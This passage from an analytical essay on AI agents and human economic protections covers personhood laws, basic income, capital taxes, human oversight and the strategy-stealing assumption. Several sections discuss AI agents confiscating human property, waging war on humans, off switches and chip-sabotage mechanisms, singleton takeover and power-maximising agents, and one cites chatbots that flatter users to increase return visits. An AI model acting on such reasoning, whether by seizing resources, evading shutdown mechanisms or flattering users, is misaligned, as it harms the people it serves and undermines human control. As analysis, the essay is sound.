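Legislators have had several motives, and preventing a war with machines doesn't seem to be among them. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes Tammy Nichols, then a state representative in Idaho: "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". The Washington bill was aimed at the Snohomish River, which voters in the city of Everett had given legal rights, but it would also deny legal status to AI, weather and astronomical objects. The sponsor of the Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on their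 software.

This last worry is reasonable, because a company could give an AI agent its own legal identity and a nearly empty bank account, then let it take the risks. Salib and Goldstein's scheme would need to set a minimum amount of money an agent must hold before it can do business, as regulators do for banks.

None of the state measures that The Regulatory Review discusses has an expiry date or a built-in scientific review. Legislators can repeal them, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, was challenging Utah's law in court in June 2026. But if Salib and Goldstein are right that granting rights early would show AI systems that humans intend to cooperate, these states are signaling the opposite during the years when humans would have to give up the least to show that intent.

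### Cooperation that grows out of competition

Salib and Goldstein treat AI as a single player. In a December 2025 talk at a San Diego workshop on life after AGI, the AI researcher Beren Millidge instead started from a world of perhaps trillions of AI systems. He was responding to a fear he traces to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so they may multiply until each has barely enough resources to keep running and none to spare for kindness or beauty. This is a harsher form of Carlsmith's worry about competing with agents that care only about growth.

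Millidge's answer begins with plankton. They live in almost uniform water and compete about as fiercely as anything can, so by the same reasoning one super-plankton should have replaced all the others long ago. In fact there is enormous variety. He gives several reasons:

- Returns diminish. Each further improvement in one ability usually brings less than the last.
- Energy is limited, so an organism that invests in speed has less for armour, and different species specialise in different things.
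- Each new species creates openings for others, such as those that eat it.
- Success attracts enemies. As a species becomes common, others gain more by learning to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

If 80% of companies used the same AI purchasing agent, suppliers would study its habits and train sales agents to take advantage of them. A company with an unusual purchasing agent would then get better prices, and the popular agent would lose customers.

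Millidge also argues that competition helped to produce human values. People who work together beat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. He thinks anger helps groups deal with cheats. Envy is useful too, because it makes people resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore the rest. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, and taught them to children. Other animals also cooperate, which suggests that cooperation has evolved many times and might emerge again in a society of AI systems.

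People are a counterexample to the claim that competition always destroys values, since competition produced them. They are a weaker reason to expect competition to produce good values, because it also produced parasites such as the tapeworm. Millidge accepts that cooperative values appear only under certain conditions, and he lists six. AI agents might fail to meet four of them and meet the other two better than people do.

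| Condition | Why it matters | What might differ among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any single member | A few agents could pull far ahead |
| Gains from dealing with each other | Cooperation has to pay | Agents that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to keep cheats in check | Agents that read each other's internal states might make cheating impossible |
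| Memory and reputation | Agents can reward and punish past behaviour | Agents will probably remember better than people |
| Good communication | Allies have to make plans and settle disputes | Agents could exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents need simple rules such as "don't steal" | Agents might work out each time whether cheating pays |

Some differences between AI agents and people could favor coexistence, while others could undermine it. If cheating became impossible, agents would cooperate more than people ever have, though they might have no use for honesty as a virtue. Unlimited calculation is more worrying. A person who believes that stealing is wrong will leave a wallet alone even when nobody is watching, but an agent that calculates every case will leave it alone only while the calculation favors doing so, which could change as soon as the owner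 can no longer retaliate.

Millidge points out that an agent stronger than any other can still be much weaker than all the others combined, so it has to worry about alliances against it. But he also explains how that gap could close. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send generals who might want to be pharaoh themselves, whereas an AI system could send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. Agents could also merge, combining their goals instead of bargaining over them.

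If enough AI agents merged, the result might be a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own authority. Millidge thinks this may be the final outcome, since no one can escape a singleton once it exists. He hopes that one formed by merger would have attractive values because it would have to persuade its members to join. That would help humans only if their own consent counted or if some members insisted on protecting them.

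### Could AI agents keep the law for themselves?

Both arguments show why AI agents might cooperate with one another. The exclusion objection is that this cooperation may not include humans. Agents could enforce contracts and respect property among themselves while taking whatever people own, just as fishing crews can keep an agreement about their shares of the catch that does nothing to protect the fish.

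The state personhood laws show how easily a legal system can draw a line between humans and AI systems. Ohio's bill would forbid AI systems to own anything, but it is unlikely to make human homeowners feel less secure, because people can tell humans from software and don't take the exclusion of software as a warning to themselves. Agents could presumably make the same distinction, which weakens the argument that they would leave human shares alone for fear of losing their own next.

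One reply is that refusing to grant property is much easier than taking it away. AI systems own nothing yet, so no lender loses collateral if they are excluded. Humans will enter the age of AI agents with land, shares, bonds and pension funds that they hold jointly with others or have borrowed against. Confiscating this property would hurt many agents that had merely lent to humans or gone into business with them. The more human and AI property is mixed, the more agents would have a selfish reason to object.

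Salib and Goldstein mention a case that supports the reply but also shows its limits. The Inquisition in Portugal singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans once a debtor was in prison, so they grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders at all. The persecution harmed third parties, as we would expect if the reply is right, but that harm didn't stop the Inquisition.

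Agents that expect to become obsolete are the most likely to defend humans out of self-interest, because they would want a rule that protects the property of those who can no longer compete. In a fast-moving economy this might be nearly all agents, since a leading agent could be outdated within a year. But this assumes that an outdated agent cares what happens to its property. It has much less reason to want such a rule if it can pass its goals and assets to a successor in the same lineage or merge with a stronger agent, which humans can't do as easily.

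Millidge's argument has a similar gap. His first condition for cooperative values is roughly equal power, which humans would eventually be far from meeting. They would also communicate more slowly than AI agents and forget more. Frequency-dependent selection keeps an ecology varied, but it doesn't guarantee any particular species a place. Plankton have stayed diverse even though many kinds have died out.

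Cooperative values sometimes extend to those outside the group that needs them to cooperate. People love their dogs, and voters in Everett gave rights to a river. But people with the same cooperative instincts also run factory farms, and Salib and Goldstein cite this as a reason not to rely on rights that the strong grant out of kindness. They were writing about AI welfare, but the warning applies equally to humans once AI agents are the stronger party.

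Millidge says in the talk that he doesn't "really have good answers" to what people should do about this. His main suggestion is to align as many AI systems as possible, so that they have the motive and the numbers to band together against the few that would harm people. Different developers could aim at somewhat different values as long as they all include treating humans decently. This could work, but it changes the argument, because humans would be safe due to many powerful agents caring about them, and competition would only help those agents win.

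Salib and Goldstein answer the objection by pointing out that war destroys resources the two sides could otherwise divide. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and either side were equally likely to win. Each side could expect to end up with 40% of the original resources, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. By the same calculation, the share humans could keep peacefully would shrink as AI agents became stronger. If the agents had a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2% of resources, they could expect about 93% from fighting, and humans could keep at most about 7% by peaceful means.

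A 7% share might be enough for Hanson's retirees, because the economy would be vast. But the share falls towards zero as victory becomes certain and easy, so a bargain that agents accept this year may look too generous to them next year. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could ignore both the losses from war and the gains from trade only if it were extraordinarily powerful. They write that "we are dead either way" if a system reaches that point.

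They also suggest ways to make war unattractive to AI agents. An off switch for AI systems would help even if it worked only some of the time, and so would an emergency mechanism that crippled the production of advanced chips, which AI systems need far more than people do. If such a mechanism meant that a war would destroy 30% of what the agents wanted, then even with a 95% chance of winning they could expect only about 67% from fighting, so they would do better to keep the peace as long as humans held less than about a third. But the mechanism might go off by accident, or someone might gain control of it and use it for blackmail. Ordinary trade would not produce it, so people would have to build it deliberately and keep it working as their opponents got better at disabling it.

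## The view that protections for people must be built on purpose

Every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour has little market value, such as the elderly and the disabled. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) cite this as a reason not to be fatalistic about a world in which hardly anyone can sell their labour. They think such payments last partly because taxpayers hold each other to them. A rich citizen who cheats on taxes faces a legal system funded by other rich citizens, who keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. Still, Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than cooperation among the wealthy. Supporters of designed protection want to build that guarantee while voters still have the power to.

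### What a yearly payment would cost

A universal basic income is the simplest of these protections, because everyone gets it. Paying only the people who lose their jobs to AI would be cheaper. But in an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that a government can't tell exactly who those people are. He also doubted that voters on ordinary wages would support paying a laid-off software engineer $200,000 a year.

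The world has about 8.3 billion people and produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year. Paying everyone $5,000 a year would cost $41.5 trillion, or about 35% of that output, and most of the money would have to cross borders. No government has attempted anything close to this. If output were ten times as large and the population the same, the payments would cost about 3.5% of output.

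Whether $5,000 is enough depends on what it buys. Suppose a woman spends $2,000 on rent, food and energy, and $3,000 on everything else. AI then halves the price of everything else, which leaves her $3,500 for rent, food and energy. If those become more than 1.75 times as expensive, she is worse off than before, even though the world is ten times richer.

Rises of that size are easy to imagine for land. The supply of land in central Lagos is fixed, so if buyers as a group keep spending the same fraction of their income on it, its price rises tenfold when their income does. Energy could become cheaper if AI makes power stations cheap to build, unless data centres use up the extra supply. In the worst case, her $2,000 of necessities would cost $20,000. A payment fixed at 35% of world output would have grown to $50,000 and would still cover them. A payment tied to an ordinary price index might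 not, because the index would average in everything that had become cheap. The formula for raising the payment therefore matters more than its initial size.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates when profits from AI could fund a basic income without new taxes. Even if no new jobs appeared, a payment costing 11% of GDP would become affordable once AI was five to six times as productive as existing automation. Raising the public's share of AI profits from 15% to about 33% would halve the productivity needed. This is encouraging because a parliament can raise that share by changing a tax rate. But 11% of today's world output is only about $1,600 per person a year.

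Nobody knows how much work AI will take over, so some economists look for policies that would do well in many futures. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) favour this approach, based on long-term scenarios for the US economy. Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 measures in cases that range from mild disruption to an economy without human labour, and recommends building on a negative income tax. Under such a tax, the state might guarantee $12,000 and withdraw 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone earning $10,000 would receive $7,000, and the payment would stop once earnings reached $24,000. If nobody could find work, everyone would get the full $12,000, and the scheme would become a basic income without a new law. The paper's recommendation comes from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which is weaker evidence than a trial with real households.

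A scheme that adjusts itself also spares ministers from having to recognise the right moment to act. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that the economy changes once agents can coordinate well enough, and that the skill of each agent is only one factor. A government that watched the test scores of individual models could therefore miss the change.

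### Who would own the machines

Money alone gives people little say over the economy that produces it. In their essay *Economic Policy for AGI* (not the longer paper of the same title), Jacobs and Imas (2026) therefore judge eleven policies on agency and democratic empowerment as well as welfare. Trammell and Ho go further by treating control over capital as the main difference between the popular proposals.

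| Scheme | What people hold | Who has to enforce it | How it could erode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | A payment, and a vote for the politicians who set it | Parliament and the tax office | A later government cuts it or lets prices outrun it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A claim on shares that the state owns for them | Ministers and fund managers | Politicians spend the fund or use its votes for their own ends |
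| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends and perhaps votes | Courts and company registers | People sell, or new shares dilute theirs |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that they can direct, stop or destroy | The holders themselves | Someone disables the switches or uses them for blackmail |

Shares have a clear advantage over taxes when a company moves abroad. If an AI company moves from France to Singapore, the French treasury may lose most of the revenue it collected from the company, but French shareholders still receive dividends. Kill switches would replace strikes, letting people who can no longer withdraw their labour shut down some machinery instead. Trammell and Ho admit that this idea might sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, but they include it to show how far control could go.

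Trammell and Ho argue that if people were left to buy shares with their basic income, many would save too little, because they grew up in a world where they could always work and the state looked after them. Widespread ownership may also protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics. But ownership may not stay widespread for long if people can sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many quickly sold theirs for cash. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop a family from using its shares to pay for an operation.

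Every scheme in the table also depends on the strong continuing to respect what the weak own. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) tries to give powerful people a reason to do so. He proposes that the companies developing AGI sell shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments, while the host government sets safety rules. In his illustration, anyone could buy one-vote shares. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to founders. No country could hold more than perhaps 20%.

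The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The company would also spread its data centres over several countries. If the US government broke its promise, other governments could seize the equipment within their borders, and rich investors everywhere, including American ones, would have money at stake. A Chinese official whose pension fund owned part of the leading American company might see slightly less need to race against it, though Bostrom expects this effect to be small for now.

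The proposal is weakest on equality, since people without savings can't buy shares. Bostrom responds by comparing it with realistic alternatives. He puts the Gini coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of humanity would have no stake. That is a good argument against nationalisation, but ownership would still be very unequal at 0.9. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor, but the scheme doesn't require them to. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence, so it would mostly affect people's starting position when that period ends.

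### Taxing capital

Bostrom's promise not to tax AI companies punitively could interfere with a different protection. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) discuss Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. If a factory owner buys more hammers than the workers can use, the extra hammers are worth little and the workers can demand higher wages. Full automation removes this limit on inequality, because the owner can also buy machines to do the workers' jobs.

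Suppose robots earn 8% a year for their owners. One family saves 90% of this income and another saves 40%, so their fortunes grow by 7.2% and 3.2% a year. If they start out equally rich, the first family is about 45 times as rich as the second after a century, while a family that started with nothing still has nothing. A yearly tax of 4% on the first family's fortune, paid out of savings, would reduce its growth to 3.2%, and the revenue could fund payments to everyone else.

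Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) quotes Trammell and Patel as calling a global progressive capital tax "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". A sales tax works well while people do most of the buying, but it would miss a growing part of the economy if AI companies put most of their output into more chips and power stations.

The tax would have to be global because capital can leave. Today a company that moves abroad may have trouble finding skilled workers there, whereas a robot factory would bring its workforce along. A single country with cheap land and no capital tax could attract much of the world's investment, and every other government would be under pressure to cut its own rate. A tax agreement therefore has the same problem as the fishing boats' catch limit, with countries in place of captains. Patel says that he and Trammell "don't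 see an obvious solution". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth and equity-sharing as possible responses to extreme unemployment, but the company says it is less certain about the right answers there.

### What work provides besides pay

People who lose their jobs might be worse off even with a generous and secure income, if those jobs gave them more than money. Google DeepMind titled an essay on this question *What is work for?*, and four of its researchers reviewed the evidence. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of people who already live without ordinary paid work, or could.

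After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher 20 years later. Retirees don't work either, yet over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. Choice seems to explain much of the difference. The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced to retire do worse than the others, even after researchers allow for health and income.

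Status matters as well. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and became pensioners, although their income and daily routine barely changed. British researchers found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. If that pattern holds, the years when AI has replaced some workers but not others could be harder on people than a world in which nobody needs a job.

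Many people would probably still want to work. Between 85% and 89% of American and Swedish lottery winners keep working, and in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million. The state could offer jobs, as the Gulf monarchies have done. In 2001 most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, where pay was high and workloads were light. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. Volunteering may provide some of the same benefits for far less money, since studies of older adults find gains from as little as an hour or two a week.

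The Gulf is also an example of the weakness that Kulveit and colleagues expect in citizens whose state relies on oil money. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments there cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to citizens' objections with repression.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but far from enough. They argue mostly by analogy from societies in which most adults work, and they left out basic income trials because the participants generally still needed jobs. In Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicts nearly the opposite problem, that people will have so much meaning in their lives that it exhausts them. He says that AI has made him work harder. But he assumes that many jobs will still require humans, so his prediction may not hold in a world where few do.

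### Decisions that the law keeps for humans

Another kind of protection guarantees people a role in certain decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them seriously, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws allow. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Data protection authorities and courts enforce these rules. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that Article 22 did not cover its credit scores because banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score itself counts as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

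The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Developers must build them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and the organisations that use them must appoint overseers with the training and authority to do so. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The rules haven't been repealed, but the delay shows how easily legislators can put off a protection that slows business down.

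Human oversight can also fade while the law stays the same. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the AI gets 1% of them wrong, and she catches half of these errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions, she fixes two mistakes a day and makes about eight new ones. Her manager will soon tell her to stop interfering, with good reason, and the case for ignoring her will get stronger as the AI improves.

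In that argument, oversight is only a way to catch errors. Human officials also matter because they can refuse orders, as police officers do when they won't shoot into a crowd, and this is a reason to keep them even if the machine is more accurate. It suggests reserving for humans a small number of decisions with large consequences, such as sending troops into a city or cutting everyone's income, rather than trying to defend human influence over four hundred loan applications a day. The people who make the reserved decisions would need enough time and job security to say no.

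### Keeping the agents' economy separate

Laws written for one decision at a time may not help much when agents make millions of trades an hour. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose thinking of agents' trading as an economy of its own and deciding how far to separate it from the human one. They expect that without such a decision, it will develop by accident with almost no barrier between the two.

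Designers could build a barrier by having agents trade in a special currency, much as gamblers use chips. If thousands of purchasing agents all misjudged the price of copper and ruined one another, the losses would stay in that currency until somebody exchanged it for ordinary money, and a regulator could slow those exchanges. Designers could also give every person's agent the same amount to start with, so that a cleaner's agent could bid against a banker's on equal terms for a place at a clinic.

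A sealed agent economy would be safe but useless, since none of its output would reach people. A useful one needs controlled trade with the human economy, and everyone who could profit from that trade has a reason to want the controls loosened. Some researchers would have no such controls at all. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents create their own digital identities, own assets and pay for computing and electricity directly in cryptocurrency, without a bank or a human sponsor. He accepts that nobody could meaningfully imprison or fine such an agent, and relies instead on self-executing contracts and damage to its reputation. Those would help agents trust one another but would do little for people outside the deal. Governments would still have some power over the agents, because the chips and power stations they depend on have to be located in some country's territory.

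### Changing what markets reward

A gate limits how much passes between agents and people, but the agents on the other side may still compete to do things that nobody wants. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, traces this problem to information that is lost as it passes from users to companies and investors. For example, someone joins a social network to make closer friends. The software records how long she scrolls, the company reports daily users, and its investors see quarterly revenue, but none of these figures shows whether she made any.

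Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to work from richer descriptions of what people value and why. An assistant might find out, for example, that a man who asks about his health wants energy and joy more than a few extra years. One approach they consider promising is an AI market intermediary, which might collect fees from 10,000 people who want closer friendships and pay clubs and apps according to how those friendships turn out. An app that only kept people scrolling would earn nothing. The intermediary could enforce this by withholding money, which regulators often can't do quickly. But Edelman and colleagues describe these approaches as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The arrangement would also give a lot of power to whoever runs the intermediary.

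*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring flourishing directly, with scores for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Its "return on flourishing" compares the improvement a project causes with its costs and risks. If employees' scores rise from 6.0 to 6.6 after a company brings in AI, while those of similar employees elsewhere rise to 6.2, the project gets credit for 0.4 points. A large gain in one area can't make up for serious harm in another, so higher pay couldn't cancel out loneliness that the company had caused.

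### Whether the measures survive being optimised

All of these schemes could fail through what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. Suppose that an AI system tries out many policies and picks the one with the highest flourishing score. Each score is *V* + *E*, where *V* is what the policy does for people's lives and *E* is everything else that moves the score, such as a friendlier wording of the survey. If *V* and *E* are independent and each follows a bell curve around zero, the real improvement to expect behind a score of *s* is

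*s* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)),

where var is the variance, the square of the typical spread. If both spread equally widely, half of the score is real. If *E* spreads three times as widely, only a tenth is. A more capable system will probably find more ways to move *E*, including ways to change what people say they want. If a few tricks can raise the score enormously, the bell curve no longer fits, and the very highest scores may contain almost no improvement at all.

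Something like this already happens with chatbots. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used chatbots for three weeks, some more flattering than others. People with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person and more likely to go back to the chatbot, so a company that counted return visits would have recorded a success.

Richer descriptions of value would make cheating harder, because a supplier would have to fake a friendship instead of a click. But somebody would still have to judge whether the friendship is real, and suppliers will learn what convinces the judge. Ruan and colleagues accept that their scores are untested and not ready to serve as a reward for AI systems. They also suggest using falling scores as an early warning, which seems more promising. A statistics office that takes no money from AI companies could interview a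 random sample of people and change some of its questions every year. No bonus or training reward would depend on the answers, so there would be much less reason to manipulate them. But the warning would protect people only if someone with the power to change course were required to act on it.

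## The view that competition among AI systems must be limited

Taxes, funds and statistics offices cost money, and whoever pays for them has less left to grow with. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked where that could lead if many kinds of minds competed freely for a long time. Some would spend part of their income on what makes life worth living, such as friendship, play and art, while others would spend everything on growing and copying themselves. The latter would have more to invest every year and would eventually own nearly everything. Civilisation could keep becoming more complex and intelligent while every kind of being that people care about died out.

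One reason for hope is that competition might keep rewarding music and wit, which may have evolved partly to show off a healthy brain, as a peacock's tail shows off a healthy bird. But minds that can inspect each other directly would have much less need to show off.

Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a policy coordinated across the whole world could prevent this outcome, by changing which kinds of mind do best. That would take a singleton, which could in principle be a democratic world government. The singleton might ban agents that spend only on growth, or tax them and give the money to other agents. It would have to start early, because agents that already owned most of the world could probably block a tax.

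### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose two groups of AI agents both earn 10% a year on what they own. The first group works for people and spends a tenth of its earnings on them, so its wealth grows by 9% a year. The second reinvests everything and grows by 10%. If the first group starts with 99% of all wealth, then after *t* years the second group's wealth, divided by the first's, is

(1/99) × (1.10/1.09)^*t*.

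The two groups own equal amounts after about 500 years, and after another 500 the second group owns 99%. A machine economy might grow much faster than that. If both groups earned 100% a year and the first still spent a tenth of its earnings, they would own equal amounts after about 90 years.

A tax can cancel the difference, as it did for the two families with different saving habits. Here, a tax of 10% on the second group's earnings would be enough. But if the second group hid half of its earnings, the tax would only delay the point at which it catches up, from about 500 years to about 1,000.

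In this example, the first group's wealth doubles every eight years, and only its share of total wealth falls. Hanson's retirees could accept that as long as the other group left them alone and the two groups didn't need the same land and energy. So growth is dangerous when combined with either scarcity or the power to take things, and Earth will probably have both.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

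Carlsmith discussed the same problem in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He thinks people often conflate two problems, and that *Meditations on Moloch*, the essay Millidge was answering, does so too.

In the first problem, competition leaves everybody worse off than they could have been, as it does with the fishing boats on the lake. Two countries each build a huge arsenal because the other is building one, though both would rather have small arsenals and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith's more exotic example is a race to settle the universe, in which each side uses enormous resources to arrive first, though all would prefer to go slower.

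The solution is coordination, which is often hard to arrange. But every party has a reason to want it, and better technology may make promises easier to verify and enforce. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases.

He is more worried about the second problem, in which good values lose out even though no party is wasting anything by its own standards. No agreement can fix that, because one of the parties likes things as they are.

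### The strategy-stealing assumption

Whether the second problem exists depends on an assumption Paul Christiano spelled out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad values could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can do something analogous and gain about as much. The humans' influence must be "flexible", meaning that they can later use it for whatever they decide they want, since they don't fully know yet.

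If an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and humans as a whole should keep about 99%. This is called the strategy-stealing argument, after a similar argument in mathematics that shows the second player in some games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it.

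Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an AI that wants only paperclips. Such an AI has to earn money, build factories and defend itself, just as an agent working for human happiness does. The two differ only in what they ultimately use their resources for. If the paperclip-maker does better by saving, the other agent can save too. In the numerical example, the first group could keep pace with the second by spending nothing for five centuries, and then spend a great deal.

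This shows that spending on good things need not be a permanent disadvantage, because some of it can wait. But that is little comfort to the people who would live and die during those five centuries. Waiting also makes many promises about the far future depend on someone eventually being willing to stop saving.

The assumption can fail in several ways. Carlsmith lists the following, among others:

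- An agent with moral scruples won't lie, cheat or steal, and its rival may be willing to do all three.
- The most effective methods might involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a cost and its rival would not.
- Some values may be easier to talk people into than others.
- An agent that doesn't stop to think may get ahead of one that does, even if it is making mistakes by its own standards.
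- An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the cost of making sure they stay the same.

In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai added that people misunderstand their own interests and can't follow complicated plans. An assistant that respects its owner's mistakes will therefore do worse than a rival that has no owner, but if it overrides them, the owner no longer controls it. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't give orders such as "start a car company", but something closer to an instruction to make money and ensure that the owner keeps control of it, which leaves the assistant free to use everything it knows. That seems right for making money, but it helps less with deciding what the owner really wants, and the two never quite settled what "short-term preferences" meant. Christiano also granted that people may hand their resources to an unaligned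 AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Agents that want growth for its own sake

The hardest case for the assumption is a power-maximising agent, which values growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith called such agents "locusts" but regretted the word during the talk because it makes them sound like pests.

Suppose two agents, one that makes paperclips and one that maximises power, reach a new galaxy. Burning most of it would let them reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip-maker refuses because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and it would gladly agree with its rivals not to burn galaxies. The power-maximiser burns the galaxy and has no reason to sign such an agreement, because it loses nothing it wants. Similarly, in an arms race, the paperclip-maker would want to stop, but the power-maximiser would be happy to keep building weapons.

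Questioners at the talk pressed Carlsmith on whether he was choosing his opponent unfairly. Some possible values will always have an advantage over ours, so finding one example proves little. He conceded that this was "a little cheat-sy" and a reason for hope, since real competition may never produce the exact opponent he describes. But he also thinks competition pushes toward such an opponent. An agent that simply likes growth doesn't have to keep checking that it serves some further purpose, which gives it an advantage over agents that seek growth as a means to something else. Firms that reward purchasing or trading agents for expansion might therefore produce half-way cases long before anything resembling a pure power-maximiser exists.

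Much also depends on whether attackers have an advantage over defenders. If a settled region is easy to defend, power-maximising agents can take only what they reach first. One reader of the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving such agents alone would lose only about 20% of the future's potential value in expectation. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people were about space warfare. The argument also relies on enormous distances, so it gives little reassurance to people who share a planet with the agents.

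### The burden of protecting people

Carlsmith also mentions that agents with good values may have to protect "frail biological humans". Agents with other values don't have this weakness. Unlike spending on art or leisure, this protection can't be postponed, because people constantly need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures.

The cost of feeding people should become less of a handicap over time. If it takes 10% of an economy's income now, and the economy grows a hundredfold while the population stays the same, it would later take only 0.1%. The cost of defending people might not fall. An opponent could threaten to release an engineered virus that kills humans but doesn't affect computers, and defences would have to improve as fast as the viruses do. An opponent could also blackmail an agent that cares about people by threatening to harm them, which wouldn't work on an agent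 that doesn't care.

This adds to the problems Carlsmith already sees in the common vision of capable AI assistants competing on behalf of human owners. An assistant as capable as any rival might still lose because it has to protect its owner.

### What Carlsmith would restrict

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require "a good deal" of preventing or restraining competition, at least with agents that maximise power. That could mean forbidding anyone to create such agents, or enforcing limits on reproduction, economic growth, military power, technical progress or the settlement of space.

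He dislikes this conclusion and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one of them would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous agent early could become a tyranny. Even a well-meaning one could stop the world from learning, as guilds and monopolies do when they keep newcomers out. Supporters of such an authority also tend to compare free competition with the kind of control they want, but the kind they get may be much worse.

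An authority set up to limit competition among AI systems may not work. It would have to foresee new kinds of agent, survive its own internal conflicts and keep its values from drifting over a very long time. Selection would also continue inside it, for instance among departments competing for its budget.

A ban that covered only power-maximising agents would avoid many of the drawbacks of limiting competition, since everyone else could compete as they liked. But it would be hard to apply, because a good agent that copies a power-maximiser's strategy saves, expands and defends itself in the same way. An inspector watching from outside can't tell the two apart until one of them starts spending. To tell them apart sooner, the inspector would need a reliable way to read an agent's goals from its internal workings. A tax on agents that never spend would also fall on prudent savers.

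Unlimited competition might be less terrible than it sounds, which affects how much control is worth accepting to prevent it. Power-maximising agents would still have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world might be full of consciousness and great variety. Carlsmith compares this prospect to nature, which people see as full of marvels and of animals eating each other alive. Millidge is more hopeful that competition would keep producing cooperation. Carlsmith thinks a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that nobody should just let it happen. This seems reasonable for anyone unsure which of these pictures is right, though it doesn't show that a world authority would be better.

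Another questioner suggested that markets reward those who serve people, so AI that has to find buyers should turn out well. Carlsmith answered that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, so they will serve human preferences for as long as humans have the money.

### Proposals to cap what AI can do

Current proposals mostly limit how capable AI becomes, not what it values. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to favour AI that remains a tool. He would cap the computing power for any system at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second when it runs. Companies would also have to pay for any harm caused by their systems that combined all three properties, even if nobody had been careless. He points out that governments have already limited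 nuclear technology and other weapons of mass destruction.

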